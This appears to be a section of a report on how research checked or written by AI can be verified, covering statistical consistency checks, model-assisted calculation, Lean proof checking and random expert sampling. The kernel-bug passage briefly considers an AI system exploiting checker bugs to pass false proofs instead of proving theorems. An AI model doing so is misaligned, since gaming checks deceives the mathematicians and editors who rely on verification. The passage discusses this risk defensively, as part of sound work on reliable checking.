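Some checks use arithmetic, formal logic or a person to reach a verdict, so they won't necessarily miss the same errors as the AI author. Confident wording can raise a paper's score from an AI referee, but it doesn't change the result of an arithmetic check. Each check covers only some kinds of error, and the process often still uses a language model at some step.

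### Fixed rules

The simplest of these checks test whether printed numbers are consistent with one another. Epskamp and Nuijten's program statcheck does this for significance tests. The article *statcheck* describes the program's four steps.

1. It converts a paper to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the standard format of psychology journals, such as *t*(28) = 2.14, *p* = .04. The 2.14 is the test statistic, and the 28 (the degrees of freedom) reflects the sample size.
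3. It recalculates the p-value from those two numbers.
4. It flags the result if the new p-value doesn't match the printed one.

This example passes because the recalculated p-value is 0.041. If the paper had printed *t*(28) = 1.94 with the same p-value, the recalculation would give 0.06. The check would flag this as a serious mismatch because the result would no longer be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it wouldn't show whether the t-value, the degrees of freedom or the p-value was wrong.

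*Making error detection easier* (2015), a Retraction Watch guest post by one of statcheck's developers, reports that half of psychology papers contain at least one such mismatch, and that an eighth contain one that might have affected a conclusion. The figure of one half seems to describe only papers that statcheck could read. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that a scan of eight journals found checkable results in 16,695 articles and flagged 49.6% of those, but found nothing to check in thousands of others.

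The program also misses many results in the papers it can read. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* describes a test on 49 articles in which it found 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand. Most of those it missed were in tables or had an extra number in the middle. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports recall above 83% and a false alarm rate below 4% in validation studies, but recall over whole papers is probably lower because of the results the program never reads.

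A check that recomputes p-values from reported test statistics can wrongly flag careful researchers. A researcher who runs five tests may multiply each p-value by five to allow for the extra chances of a fluke, and so report 0.05 where the test statistic alone gives 0.01. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* lists such corrections among the causes of false flags. A researcher who needed to make the correction but reported 0.01 would not be flagged.

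Even so, a rule that takes little effort to apply and catches slips before publication is worth having. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* covers more than 7,000 articles from two journals that began using statcheck in peer review and two similar journals that did not. Mismatches fell steeply in the journals that used it. The journals were not chosen at random, so other changes at the same time may have contributed.

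GRIM is an even simpler check of whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.45. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 86 gives 86 ÷ 25 = 3.44, and a total of 87 gives 87 ÷ 25 = 3.48, so no set of answers averages 3.45. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, says impossible averages usually result from carelessness and only rarely from dishonesty.

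With 25 people, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so a randomly mistyped average has a 75% chance of failing the GRIM test. With 80 people, the chance falls to 20%. With 100 or more, every two-decimal average is possible and GRIM can't detect anything, so *Statistical heartburn*, an examination of four papers about pizza diners, notes that nearly all the samples in those papers had fewer than 100 people.

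Neither rule would expose the childcare paper's invented data, because its averages and p-values all come from the same file and would be consistent with each other. GRIM is better at catching someone who makes up an average without making up the underlying answers.

Applying the rules also takes some knowledge of the study. If each person's score is the average of their answers to four questions, 25 people give 100 answers, and a mean of 3.45 is possible after all. A language model could work out such details and read the tables that statcheck skips. The check would then cover more papers, but a misread table would produce a false flag, and the arithmetic would not reveal the misreading.

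### Calculations that a model sets up

Zubeldia and colleagues go further with Skepthical, the multi-stage referee from the planted-error tests, by having language models choose what to check and ordinary programs do the calculations.

- For mathematics, a model extracts the paper's key statements. A computer algebra program then tests whether two expressions are equal, or another program tests whether the units on both sides of an equation agree.
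- For numbers, the system writes and runs Python code to see whether figures in the paper are consistent.
- For citations, the system downloads the cited papers, but a model still gives the verdict.

One of the planted errors changed γ² = 1/(1 − *v*²) to γ² = 1/√(1 − *v*²), where *v* is a speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Neither side has units, so checking units can't catch this error, but a calculation can. At *v* = 0.6, the correct formula gives 1.5625 and the altered one gives 1.25. The program still needs something to compare the altered formula with. If the model supplies the standard definition of γ, the comparison exposes the error, but if the model works out γ from the altered formula, both sides will agree and the error will pass.

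The same thing could happen with the childcare paper's p-value. A model that had learned the author's mistake would repeat it in a script, get 0.02 without any error in the calculation, and report a match. Reproduction agents that write their own code have this weakness too, as do the scripts the agent-run journal used to test its referees' criticisms.

Skepthical's calculations did not help it find more errors than the best plain model, GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence prompt and no tools. In astrophysics, both found 80.0% of the numerical errors and 73.8% of the mathematical ones. Zubeldia and colleagues argue that the results are still not equivalent, because anyone can read and rerun Skepthical's calculations, whereas GPT-5.5's reasoning about a given equation is opaque. This is an advantage, especially for an author who wants to dispute a reported error, but only if somebody reads the calculations.

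Skepthical's low rate of false complaints is less impressive for mathematics than for other errors. The team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical complaints were false, including complaints Skepthical made. If the module mistranslated an equation while reviewing a paper and made the same mistake while marking the review, a false complaint would count as correct.

### Proof checkers

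A mathematical proof allows a much stronger check if someone writes it as a formal proof, in which every step follows from the basic rules of logic. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 an AI system wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

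Lean, the most widely used proof checker among mathematicians, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts each step of a proof only if a fixed rule allows it. One such rule permits the conclusion "B" once "A" and "if A, then B" have been established. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the step. If it accepts a proof that a model found by guessing, the result is therefore as certain as if the model had found the proof by careful reasoning.

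The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, that consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all in a reasonable time, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

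1. The formal statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate programs compared the theorem at the end of the proof with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

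Only the first of these took human judgement, and it concerned very little text. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Mathlib's statement, which in ordinary notation is

if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

A mathematician who trusts the checkers has to understand this line and the definition of ζ, but not the 17 million lines of proof.

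Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on the proof and on a more general theorem that Alpöge had proved. Rubinstein confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a proof could pass by assuming its own conclusion somewhere in the code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Its theorem statements were word for word the same, so nobody had to check them again, and six kernels had accepted the proof by the next day.

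#### Faults in the checker itself

A kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Both bugs have since been fixed.

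A second checker built differently gives some protection, though the Collatz case shows that two checkers can still fail on the same proof. Paulson (2026), who works on a rival system, doubted in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that a second checker was worth the trouble, and knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past the main kernel. But de Moura reports that a later search with an AI system specialising in security found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one.

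Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee doesn't rest on Claude's judgement. It does assume that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. con-ron, a translation of the checker into another language, guards against those faults.

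Bugs of this kind were a worry mainly because an AI system might find it easier to exploit one than to prove a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), the developer who supervised the work on con-leche, reports never having seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. The Riemann proof also passed con-leche, so doubting it because of such bugs would be unreasonable.

#### Whether the statement says what people mean

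A more ordinary risk is that the checker accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, and so cannot be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

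A mistake that makes a formal statement unprovable would soon come to light, because anyone trying to prove the statement would fail. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the main results may well be right, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would be misled about what had been checked.

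A formal statement can also be wrong because of the definitions it relies on. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formally stated conjectures, deliberately leaves out one extension of the hypothesis for this reason. Mathlib defines the function that the extension needs by an infinite sum, and Lean assigns the sum the value 0 wherever it doesn't converge. This would give the function zeros that the real one doesn't have, making the formal version of the conjecture false whether or not the conjecture itself is true.

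Checking definitions can be a lot of work. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrongly defined list of groups would probably have made the theorem false. If one language model writes the definitions and another compares them with the paper, the result still depends on the models' judgement, however many kernels accept the proof.

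People may not understand a proof even after it has been checked. A proof checked in Lean has established that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians are still working out why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI systems. The draft of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it doesn't prove.

### Expert checks on a random sample

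Most research can't be turned into a formal proof, and people can't read every paper that AI checkers pass. They can read a random sample. If a share *p* of the passed papers has a serious error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen papers are all free of one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the experts find nothing wrong in any of them. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean sample at least 5% of the time is given by

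(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an editor checks *n* papers and finds no bad ones, the editor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. It takes 30 clean papers to show that the rate is below 10%, and 300 to show that it is below 1%. One bad paper among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of papers, as long as that number is large. At two hours per paper, a sample of 300 takes 600 hours whether the AI checkers have passed 10,000 papers or a million. The method also doesn't require estimating how far the checkers' mistakes overlap, because it directly measures what the whole panel has missed, whether the misses come from shared training or from errors that are hard for any checker to catch.

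Having experts read a sample of the papers that a checker passed can supply the recall figure that a literature scan lacks. In the earlier invented scan of 10,000 papers, the checker flagged 1,300, of which 350 had serious errors, and passed the other 8,700. Suppose experts read 300 of the passed papers and find serious errors in five. That suggests about 145 faulty papers among the 8,700, and recall of 350 ÷ (350 + 145), or 71%. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

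The sample has to be random, unlike the familiar entries Torrey picked from the astrophysics list. The result applies only to the papers and checkers that the sample came from. If authors start revising their papers to suit the AI referee, or the journal switches to a new model, the experts need to check a new sample.

The main weakness is that experts can count only the errors they recognise. If they notice a share *r* of faulty papers and find none in a sample of *n*, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ (*n* × *r*). The *BMJ* reviewers caught roughly 30% of major errors. With *r* at 0.3, finding no faulty papers in a sample of 300 shows only that the error rate is below about 3.3%, and showing that it is below 1% would take a sample of 1,000.

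Experts can't see some errors at all, such as the childcare paper's made-up data, so a clean sample of any size is no evidence that those errors are absent. Giving the experts the code, the logs and a new copy of the data would help, but each paper would then take far longer than two hours. Checking 100 papers this way is probably better than reading 1,000.

This check can also depend on a language model's judgement if the experts ask a model what is wrong with each paper, as some of ICML's reviewers did despite the ban. They will then tend to miss what the model misses, and the 3/*n* rule will make the result look more certain than it is.

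### Questions no calculation can settle

Suppose the childcare paper passed every check: the employment figures are genuine, the code matches the text, a sound method still gives a p-value of 0.02, and an expert who drew the paper at random found no mistake. Someone would still have to judge whether the paper measures the right thing. It may count a mother who works three hours a week as employed, in which case a 15-point rise in employment could mean much less than it seems to. The subsidy might also have been meant to help children, and the paper has no data on them.

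Zubeldia and colleagues left such matters out of their benchmark because they generally have no clear right answer. Experts may disagree about them even after reading the same evidence. The childcare paper uses the states without a subsidy to estimate what would have happened in the others. If the states that introduced the subsidy did so because their economies were already picking up, it might have had no effect even if the calculation was flawless.
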